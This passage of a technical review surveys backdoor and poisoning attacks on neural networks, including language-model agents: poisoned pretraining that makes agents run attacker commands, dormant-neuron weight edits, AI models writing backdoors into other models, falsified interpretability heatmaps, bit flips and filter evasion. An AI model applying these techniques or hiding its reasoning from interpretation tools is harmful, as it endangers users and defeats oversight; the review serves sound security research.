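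They also poisoned fine-tuning data. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. They fitted a formula to these results, with k poisoned samples in a dataset of n:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the k needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

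The 250-document figure applies to one easy behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that this rewriting removes gibberish poison but keeps about two-thirds of claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Souly and colleagues measured the 250-document backdoor at the end of pretraining and did not test whether it would survive realistic later training.

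### Backdoors that make an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior and followed it through all of training. Their backdoor makes an agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. By replacing the script, the attacker can change what the backdoor does even after the model is in use.

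They pretrained Qwen3-design models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. At the main poison rate of 0.1%, 100 million of these tokens were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all with clean data and tasks. An attacker could also poison an agent's training environment.

One of their two triggers was a string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. Users at that company might type such a path themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use.

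Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations imitate conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations are prose documents, such as technical notes, that state the link between trigger and command as a fact. They had a language model write both kinds on many topics and in many styles, so that the documents had only that link in common.

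They sampled 32 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. Their reason is that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-sample rate, the share of all answers that contain the command, is closer to the risk in one encounter. For declarations, the rates after the last training stage, averaged over three training runs, were:

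| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 samples | Single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The measure greatly affects the results for the weaker backdoors and obscures how unevenly success was spread across prompts. In one run with the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the command in 3.96% of single samples. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, about 73% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 tries. Only 20% did, and on those prompts the command appeared in about a fifth of the answers.

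With the ordinary string, the 32-sample rate ranged across training runs from 24.4% to 83.5% for models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 87.9% to 96.7% for those with 4 billion. The trigger worked equally well on file paths that were in the poisoned data and on those that weren't, so the models had learned the general pattern.

Demonstrations were much less effective than declarations. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they reached 3.2% with the ordinary string and almost nothing with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean chats can overwrite, while declarations teach a belief, which nothing in the clean data corrects. They did not test this explanation directly.

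The poisoned models' performance without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On versions of the rare-string tests without the trigger, the finished models trained on declarations produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and clean models never produced it.

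### Why some backdoors survive later training

Hu and colleagues found that clean training after supervised fine-tuning hardly affected the strongest backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the 32-sample rate for the ordinary string was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was only 30.2% right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format. Sanderson and colleagues got the opposite result with a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning.

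Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. To poison an example, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After DPO or PPO on clean data, the compliance rate was close to zero in all four models.

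Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, based on runs where they poisoned both the fine-tuning and the preference data. In the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs gave 100% success, compared with 92.8% when they put all 1.5% into DPO. With PPO, poisoned preferences alone did almost nothing, but they worked in the larger models if the researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning data.

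These runs are weak evidence for a dormant backdoor. The backdoor was still active when the poisoned preference training started, so they show that poisoned preferences can preserve a backdoor, not that they can revive one. In a better test, Sanderson and colleagues put a round of clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not come back.

Timing may not fully explain the different results. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor earlier, but the harmful-request backdoor of Zhang and colleagues also dated from pretraining, and it disappeared. Poison added during fine-tuning can also survive later training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on the fine-tuning data of a reasoning model succeeded 60% of the time before a round of DPO and 56% afterwards. In another model, further clean fine-tuning lowered the success rate only from 81% to 80%.

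A better explanation is that a backdoor tends to survive later training that doesn't address the behavior it produces. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests and then trained on preferences for harmless answers to such requests. Hu and colleagues drew their preference pairs from the same public collection, but training on how to answer harmful requests has little to do with running a command during a routine task. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation especially well, because all their backdoors went through the same kind of later training. Safety training removed the backdoor for complying with harmful requests but not the ones for producing gibberish or repeating prompts. Souly and colleagues likewise trained Pythia to answer German questions in English, which almost eliminated their German backdoor.

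The strength of the later training may also matter. Sanderson and colleagues used a DPO learning rate five times that of Hu and colleagues, and a β of 0.1 instead of 0.2, both of which let the model move further from its starting point. But Hu and colleagues went through their preference data three times, and Sanderson and colleagues only once. The amount of poison also differed, with 100 million tokens in one study and 90 examples in the other. The 32-sample measure cannot explain the disagreement, since the 4-billion-parameter model still gave the command in half of single samples. Settling the question would require an experiment that plants both behaviors at both stages and then applies the same clean training to every resulting model.

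It is also unclear whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. Hu and colleagues found that they did, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the reverse in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They poisoned the pretraining data, without a trigger, using short questions and answers that favored one company over a competitor. At a poison rate of 0.1%, this raised the preference for the favored company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model retained about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%.

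The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Graf and colleagues drew their poison from only 40 question-and-answer pairs for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues varied theirs widely. Graf and colleagues also measured a mild preference that anyone asking about the companies would encounter, while Hu and colleagues measured a specific response to a trigger. Writing the poison as prose was not enough to make it last. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels marking questions and answers, the poison had no effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

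### Count or share?

For a given behavior and training setup, the number of poisoned samples predicts an attack's success much better than their share of the training data does. The experiments of Souly and colleagues are strong evidence of this, because they changed the amount of clean data by large factors and the results barely changed. Percentages can also mislead because they depend on which examples the researchers include in the total. The 90 poisoned examples used by Sanderson and colleagues made up 2% of the refusals but less than 0.4% of the whole fine-tuning set.

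But no single number of documents works for every behavior. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs that together covered both triggers and all three model sizes, and the agents never gave the command. Some of the gap is due to document length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues', so 250 of the shorter ones contain only about 50,000 tokens.

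Counting tokens instead of documents closes that part of the gap. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, at their lowest poisoning rate (0.0005%) for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string. That is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. The finished agent gave the command on 1.4% of prompts when it had 32 tries at each, and in 0.07% of single samples. But Hu and colleagues measured these rates after all the later training, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs before any, so the results can't be used to tell how much harder the command was to learn.

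Hu and colleagues also got different results from equal numbers of poisoned documents. They trained three sizes of model, each with 50,000 declaration documents for the rare string, on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively. The final 32-sample rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The 20.8% rate is higher than in any of the three main runs at that model size, which used about ten times as much poison. Each rate comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the variation, but the results don't support a precise threshold in either documents or percentages.

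Adding clean data can strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained the same name, the trigger. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the instruction, in response to prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of prompts containing the trigger. Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

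They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger always occur together, so training can attribute the hidden behavior to either, and it favors the task because that is the larger feature. Clean examples of the same task rule the task out and leave the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model predicts that the fraction of the behavior that carries over is

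L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues use, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), it makes no difference how much of it there is.

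The number of poisoned examples still limits L, which can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p). In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

This may also help explain why extra clean data made so little difference when Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests. For every poisoned request, they included a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused, so the model always had the contrast it needed to single out the trigger. Clarke and colleagues mostly fine-tuned two small language models, and have not tested whether clean data strengthens poison in the same way during pretraining.

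## Changing parameters directly while keeping the model useful

A data poisoner can leave it to the victim to produce a useful model, because the victim does the training and most of the training data is clean. An attacker who changes the parameters and hands over the finished model has no such help. No honest training follows, so any accuracy the attacker destroys stays lost, and a user who tests the model may reject it. These attackers therefore usually minimize a sum of two losses:

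min over θ of L_task(θ) + λ L_adv(θ)

Here L_task is the ordinary loss on the model's real task, L_adv is the adversarial loss, and λ sets the weight given to L_adv. Without L_task, the attack could succeed but leave the model useless for anything else.

In the one-parameter model from the first section, increasing λ moves the answer away from the correct one and toward the attacker's. For x = 2, the correct answer is 6. Suppose the attacker wants 2. The sum is then (2θ − 6)² + λ(2θ − 2)², which is lowest at θ = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). The model answers 5.64 when λ = 0.1, 4 when λ = 1, and 2.36 when λ = 10.

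The two losses conflict this sharply because both depend on the same single parameter. Suppose the model instead predicts θx + φt, where t is 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. With θ = 3 and φ = −4, it outputs 6 without the trigger and 2 with it, so both losses are zero for any λ. How much performance an attacker must give up therefore depends heavily on whether the model has capacity that ordinary inputs don't use.

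Backdoor poisoning minimizes the same kind of sum, because training on n_c clean and n_p poisoned examples minimizes a loss proportional to L_task + (n_p/n_c) L_adv. The ratio n_p/n_c takes the place of λ, so a poisoner who controls 1% of the data is limited to a λ of about 0.01, while an attacker with write access to the parameters can choose any value.

### Dormant neurons in language models

Attackers have recently looked for this kind of spare capacity in language models. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited models that work as command-line agents, so that a trigger in the agent's context makes the model output a command the attacker chose. They changed only the last feed-forward block, a layer of units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the text so far and, when active, pushes the prediction of the next token in a fixed direction. One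 edited model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, has more than 12,000 neurons in this block.

Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching it off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)]

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the changed model give to t as the next token. It is zero when the two models agree completely. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B and the larger Qwen3.6-27B, they could switch off 128 neurons and keep the average divergence below 0.001.

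The attack needs about one dormant neuron for each token of the command. The rewired neurons stay mostly inactive on ordinary inputs and push the model toward the right tokens when the trigger is present. Zeng and colleagues also proved that such an edit can leave other behavior almost alone. If switching off the chosen neurons causes an average KL divergence of κ, then there are new weights for them that produce the command and change the model's other predictions, on average, by at most

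√(κ/2) + ε

where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. The change here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens. For κ = 0.001, the bound is about 2 percentage points. The proof assumes that a linear test on the model's internal state can tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones, and the bound covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker took into account.

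When Zeng and colleagues calculated the weights directly from this construction, the edited neurons often stayed slightly active on ordinary inputs, and their large output weights amplified the effect. They then refined the edit by minimizing

L_adv + λ_KL KL(original‖edited) + two smaller penalties

where the penalties discourage activity in the edited neurons, and any rise in the probability of the command, when the trigger is absent. The weights λ now multiply the terms that protect performance, so a larger λ means a more cautious attacker. In one setting with Nemotron-Terminal-8B, refinement cut the average KL divergence on ordinary inputs from 2.82 to 0.0022, and the edited model predicted the command in 99.7% of triggered sessions. In some other settings the lower divergence came at the price of a lower success rate.

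Nemotron-Terminal-8B needed very little data to learn the command. With 23 example sessions instead of 2,405, the success rate was still 98.8%, but the divergence was eight times as high, at 0.018. The extra sessions mainly helped preserve the model's original behavior. On Qwen3.6-27B, they instead raised the success rate from 51.0% to 83.7%, and divergence was low with both datasets.

The refined edits lowered benchmark scores only slightly. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Qwen3.6-27B's score fell from 61.7% to 57.5% or 60.4%, depending on the edit. On a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original model completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. Each model had one attempt per task, so that difference could be due to chance. A user who ran these benchmarks would have little reason to suspect tampering. However, a detector that examined only the weights flagged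 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones.

The high success rates call for some caution because they mostly come from recorded sessions, where the model predicts tokens but doesn't act on them, and from a short, harmless test command. Zeng and colleagues also trained a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B to produce a file-deleting command in the formats that different agent programs require. It succeeded 26% and 75% of the time with two programs whose formats were in the training examples, and 40% of the time with a third whose format was not.

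An attacker who changes parameters directly needs write access to the weights before deployment. People who upload checkpoints to a public site have this access, as do some employees of a developer. The attacker does not need control over the victim's agent software.

### Language models that edit other models

The idea of chaining dormant neurons came from Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI system, in February 2026. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether language models could carry out a whole edit. They gave five general-purpose models the weights of a target network and a written description of the backdoor. The editing models had no task data and could not run the target or compute gradients.

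The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a language model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. All five editors planted a working backdoor in the digit network without lowering its accuracy of 94.99%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed only six parameters to do it. The other two targets were harder:

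| Editor | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

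On ResNet-18, planting the backdoor was easier than keeping the classifier accurate. Four of the editors reached 100% success, but three of them reduced the classifier's accuracy by between 6 and 22 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest parameters of the four, 29,769 out of about 11 million, but did the most damage. Its edited classifier mistook 24.4% of ordinary images from other classes for airplanes, the backdoor's target class. These results cover only the edited models available to Wang and colleagues, so they don't show how often a new request would succeed.

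Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same targets on poisoned data, which allows a direct comparison of how much each method reduces performance. On ResNet-18, poisoning left slightly higher accuracy than Astra's edit (90.7%) but succeeded less often (94.6%). On the fine-tuned Qwen model, both methods always succeeded, and accuracy was 94.0% after poisoning and 94.5% after the edit. In this study, skilled editing and poisoning reduced performance by about the same amount.

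In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the editor test its work. They used a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same editor that failed on Qwen2.5-0.5B. It had a few hundred labeled reviews and could run the target model, but it still had no gradients. The backdoor was meant to make the target model classify a positive film or business review as negative when a certain symbol followed it. In 18 sessions on three language models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, the average success rate was 99.2%, at $1.74 and 16.5 minutes per session. Wang and colleagues used different targets and tasks, but the gap in results is so large that feedback from the target model probably matters a great deal.

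The feedback mainly helped limit side effects. The editor's first attempts already flipped an average of 67–90% of positive reviews, depending on the model. But they also raised errors by 25 to 55 percentage points on inputs with slightly different symbols, which the model should have ignored. After revision, the increase was under 4 points. Average scores on seven multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest average loss on any general test was 1.7 points, on mathematics problems with a strict answer format.

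However, the side effects were small mainly on the kind of text the editor had tested. When Liu and colleagues took models edited with business reviews and tested them on film reviews, which are longer and more varied, the worst error increase on near-miss symbols averaged 9.9 points, compared with 3.6 on business reviews. Damage can also be missed if only overall accuracy is measured. On ordinary film or business reviews from outside the editing data, one model made more mistakes on positive reviews and fewer on negative ones, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

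### Backdoors as edited knowledge

In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor used a rank-one update. A layer with weight matrix W turns an input vector x into Wx. A rank-one update adds αuvᵀ to W, where u and v are vectors and α is a number, and the output becomes

Wx + α(v · x)u

The edit moves the output in the direction u unless x is at right angles to v, in which case the output doesn't change. An edit can therefore change almost every number in a matrix and still have little effect on the output for most inputs, provided that the trigger has a large component along v and most other inputs have almost none.

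Researchers originally developed such updates to correct single facts in a language model without retraining it. BadEdit, a method from 2024, treats a backdoor as another such fact, one that links a trigger to an output. This is harder than editing an ordinary fact because the trigger has to work in any context. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), BadEdit had high success rates on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B, with minimal loss of performance on clean inputs, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues point out that BadEdit also needs a person to choose which layer to change, whereas their own editor selected the layer automatically.

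Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which Mithril Security used this type of edit to make the open model GPT-J-6B state one particular falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed normal.

### False explanations

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the apparent reasons for a model's decisions while preserving the decisions themselves. Tools such as Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produce a heatmap showing how much each part of an image contributed to a decision. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. A regulator can check the model's accuracy on test data but needs such a tool to find the bias, so the developer alters the model until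 the tool no longer shows it.

They fine-tuned three image classifiers on ImageNet with the combined objective. In one version, the adversarial loss is

L_adv(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i (1/d) ‖h_i(θ) − m‖²

where h_i(θ) is the heatmap for image i, with d values, and m is a fixed pattern that is 1 around the edge of the image and 0 in the middle. Minimizing it makes the tool highlight the edge of every image, whatever the image shows. Other versions suppress the pixels that originally mattered most, or move the center of the heatmap away from where it was. The most ambitious version swaps the explanations of two classes, so that in a picture with an elephant and a fire truck, the tool highlights the truck as the reason for the answer "elephant".

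The manipulated models lost only about 2% in top-1 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class comes first, and about 1% in top-5 accuracy, which counts it as right if the correct class is among the first five. The smallest top-1 loss was 0.2 percentage points and the largest was 3.1, when ResNet50 fell from 76.1% to 73.0%. The three simpler versions fooled the tool they targeted on more than half of 10,000 test images in 17 of 18 combinations of model, tool and version. Heo and colleagues set the thresholds for what counted as fooling after looking at the heatmaps.

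Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed which pixels one model relied on or only its heatmap. They altered pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the prediction deteriorated. Altering the pixels that the original heatmap ranked highly affected the original and manipulated models almost equally. Altering those that the fooled heatmap ranked highly had less effect than altering random pixels. The manipulated model was still making its decisions in much the same way, and the fooled heatmap was a false explanation of them.

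This is possible because the heatmaps depend on gradients, and two models can give the same answers on nearly all images but have different gradients. Some explanations are much harder to falsify without losing accuracy, though. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image, so an attacker has to control the gradients over a whole region around each image. Making it produce a convincing false explanation lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10%.

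Heo and colleagues chose λ separately for each attack, from 0.25 to 15, and do not report how accuracy changes when only λ varies. Their results do show that a large λ doesn't guarantee a successful attack. With λ = 15, the swap on DenseNet121 succeeded on at most 4% of images and lowered top-1 accuracy by 2.5 to 2.7 points. With λ = 2, the same swap aimed at LRP on VGG19 succeeded on about 95%.

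Later work applied the same idea to individual neurons. Researchers often try to work out what a neuron does by collecting the images that activate it most strongly. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, minimized

α L_adv(θ) + (1 − α) L_keep(θ)

which is the combined objective again, with λ = α/(1 − α). L_keep measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model, so it preserves the original's mistakes along with its correct answers. In one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, they replaced every one of the top images for all the channels (groups of neurons that look for the same pattern), and accuracy dropped by less than half a point.

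### Handcrafted backdoors

The attacks on explanations still use training to change the model, but Hong and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a backdoor in an image classifier by setting weights by hand. Some neurons in a trained network respond to fairly arbitrary patterns and have little influence on the output. The attack strengthens these neurons' response to the trigger and connects them to the output for the attacker's chosen class. On ordinary images the neurons barely activate, and the network works as before. In the convolutional networks they examined, Hong and colleagues could manipulate any one of about 90% of the filters with less than a 5% loss of accuracy.

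The handcrafted backdoors were tested on four image datasets and four network designs, and compared with backdoors in models trained on data in which 5–20% of the images were poisoned. The handcrafted backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by about 3% at most. Neither method consistently reduced accuracy more than the other. On handwritten digits, poisoned models kept the original accuracy of 97%, while handcrafted ones fell to 94% or 95%. On photographs of house numbers, one poisoned network fell from 81% to 74%, while the handcrafted version stayed at 81%.

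Handcrafting also needed fewer samples. On CIFAR-10, it always succeeded with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a comparable success rate. The handcrafter uses the images to observe how the neurons respond and can take them from a public source, whereas the poisoner has to get them into the training set. However, the handcrafter needs complete access to the finished model. Handcrafting took a few minutes for the simpler networks and an hour for the most complex one.

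Hong and colleagues then tested whether a user could repair the backdoored models by fine-tuning them for five epochs on clean data. The success rate of handcrafted backdoors fell by at most about 11 percentage points, and that of poisoned ones by up to 16. The handcrafted backdoors mostly survived better because ordinary images hardly activated the altered neurons, so the gradients were small and fine-tuning changed those neurons little. In one case on CIFAR-10, however, the poisoned backdoor had a 96% success rate after fine-tuning, compared with 92% for the handcrafted one.

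Results were more mixed for pruning, which shows that direct access to the weights does not guarantee a more durable backdoor. In pruning, the user removes filters that stay inactive on clean images, accepting up to a 5% loss of accuracy. Afterward, the handcrafted backdoors had success rates 9–27 percentage points higher than the poisoned ones on house numbers, but 5–17 points lower on CIFAR-10, where poisoned models kept success rates of 93–98%.

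Fine-tuning sometimes restored a handcrafted model's accuracy to its original level. Hong and colleagues note that an attacker could therefore fine-tune the model on clean data before delivering it. The attacker would then be doing the honest training that the victim does in a poisoning attack.

### Weights that survive the victim's fine-tuning

When the victim downloads a checkpoint and fine-tunes it, the attacker no longer controls the final parameters. Kurita and colleagues write this attacker's problem as

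θ_P = arg min L_adv(FT(θ))

where FT(θ) stands for the parameters after the victim has fine-tuned θ. The attacker also needs the fine-tuned model to perform as well as one that started from clean weights. This is a bilevel problem like the data poisoner's, except that the attacker chooses where the victim's training starts instead of what data it uses.

Kurita and colleagues simplify it by looking at the first step of fine-tuning. If L_FT is the victim's loss and η the learning rate, that step changes the adversarial loss by approximately

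−η ∇L_adv(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, this number is positive and the step weakens the backdoor. The attack therefore minimizes

L_adv(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_adv(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

so that it pays a penalty whenever the two gradients conflict. This λ has a different role from the one in the combined objective, because it sets the weight of surviving fine-tuning. The full method also gives the rare words that serve as triggers an internal representation close to that of words typical of the attacker's class. Since rare words seldom come up in the victim's data, fine-tuning hardly changes them.

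The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's learning rate or optimizer, but needs data for a similar task. When Kurita and colleagues used reviews from other sources to attack a film-review classifier, their full method made the classifier label every triggered negative review as positive. Its clean accuracy was 92.2–92.4%, compared with 92.9% for an untampered model. The attack worked less well on spam, which tends to contain strong evidence that it is spam. Even with the victim's own dataset, the attack got only about 60% of triggered spam past the filter, though clean performance fell by only 0.2%.

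Fine-tuning on clean data after the attack does not always restore performance. Kurita and colleagues also tried training the checkpoint on poisoned data from another set of film reviews, without the penalty. After the victim's fine-tuning, the classifier's accuracy was only 83.1%, and the backdoor worked 14.5% of the time. Training without the penalty had damaged the starting weights too badly for fine-tuning to repair them fully, and a victim would probably have noticed the low accuracy.

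A victim who fine-tunes more aggressively can weaken even the full attack. With a learning rate two and a half times as high and smaller batches, the attack's success rate on film reviews fell to between 50% and 63%, but the same settings reduced the accuracy of an untampered model from 92.9% to 90.9%. Some newer attacks exploit fine-tuning. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, makes the victim's fine-tuning part of the attack.

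### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also alter a model while it is running by flipping the bits that store its weights. Some bits affect a weight's value far more than others. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and 23 hold its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains that weights stored as 8-bit integers behave similarly on a smaller scale.

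The usual way to flip bits is Rowhammer, which repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip until the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighboring rows. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine or permission to write to the model, and the checkpoint on disk doesn't change. But the attacker must run software on the machine that holds the model and arrange its memory so that the chosen weights land on bits that can be flipped. *TFL* (2026) first mapped its test machine's memory and found about 5.5 million such bits.

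*SBFA* (2025) traces the bit-flip attack on neural networks to work by Rakin and colleagues in 2019. These attacks use gradients to find the bits that would do the most harm if changed. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports that one such attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 flips, and that a later attack reduced that of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 67.3% to 0% with three. *SBFA* describes an attack that needs a single flip.

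These are availability attacks, so the attacker does not need to preserve performance, and the main difficulty is reaching the right bits. Other bit-flip attackers want the model to keep working. *TFL* uses at most 50 flips in a language model's last layer for a targeted attack, and Hong and colleagues describe a method by Rakin and others that plants a backdoor by greatly increasing a small number of weights. The combined objective applies again to these attackers, who can also change only a few bits.

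### Sabotage before training

An attacker can ruin a model by changing its parameters before training. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) rearranged a network's random starting weights without changing their values, so the weights' average and spread still looked normal. The rearrangement grouped small and negative weights together so that many neurons output zero for almost any input, which left the network with much less capacity to learn.

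The victim then trained on clean data with an unaltered procedure. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy reached only about 50% instead of more than 90%. On handwritten digits, it also stopped at 50%, while the same kind of network normally exceeds 98%. The attacker needs access to the starting weights but no knowledge of the data. They want to limit the damage, because a network that learned nothing would make the victim suspicious.

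## What each attacker has to hide, and from whom

Even a saboteur who tampers with a network before training has to avoid suspicion, which fits badly with the common view that data poisoners worry about getting caught while attackers who alter models worry about breaking them. That view combines four claims, and any of them can fail without the others:

- Poisoned data has to pass inspection.
- Data poisoners don't have to protect the model's performance.
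- Attackers who alter a model have to protect its performance.
- Attackers who alter a model don't have to evade detection.

### Getting poison past a filter

The simplest data sanitization rejects extreme values, which limits the effect of each poisoned sample. Suppose a victim has 99 clean values with an average of 0, and an attacker wants to raise the average to 1. The attacker can do this by adding a single value of 100. If the victim rejects anything above 10, the attacker needs k values of 10 such that 10k/(99 + k) = 1, which gives k = 11. The attack still works, but the poison now makes up 10% of the data instead of 1%. With a cutoff of 2, the attacker would need 99 values, or half the data, and with a cutoff of 1, no number of added values would be enough.

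In practice, defenders often have to set the cutoff using data that may already contain poison. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters for problems with two classes. Each filter assigns every sample x with label y a score, and the defender discards the highest-scoring samples in each class, for example the top 5%. With μ_y for the average of class y, the filters are:

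- L2, which scores a sample by its distance from its class average, ‖x − μ_y‖.
- Slab, which uses |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|, so that only distance along the line between the two class averages counts.
- Loss, which uses the sample's loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison.
- SVD, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and measures how far x lies outside them.
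- Nearest neighbors, which uses the distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbor.

Attackers can evade a nearest-neighbor filter by clustering their poison. In the averaging example, the filter would catch the single value of 100, but each of the eleven 10s has ten identical neighbors and gets a score of zero. Clustering works less well against the L2 and slab filters, because a little poison hardly moves a class average. To get past these filters, Koh and colleagues treated the cutoffs as constraints and searched for the most harmful points that satisfied them.

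The search for poisoned points is another bilevel problem, and one shortcut is to start by choosing the parameters that training should produce. The attacker picks "decoy" parameters that do badly on test data but fit the training data well, then looks for poisoned points that would lead training to them. The trained model fits these points well, so discarding high-loss samples doesn't remove them.

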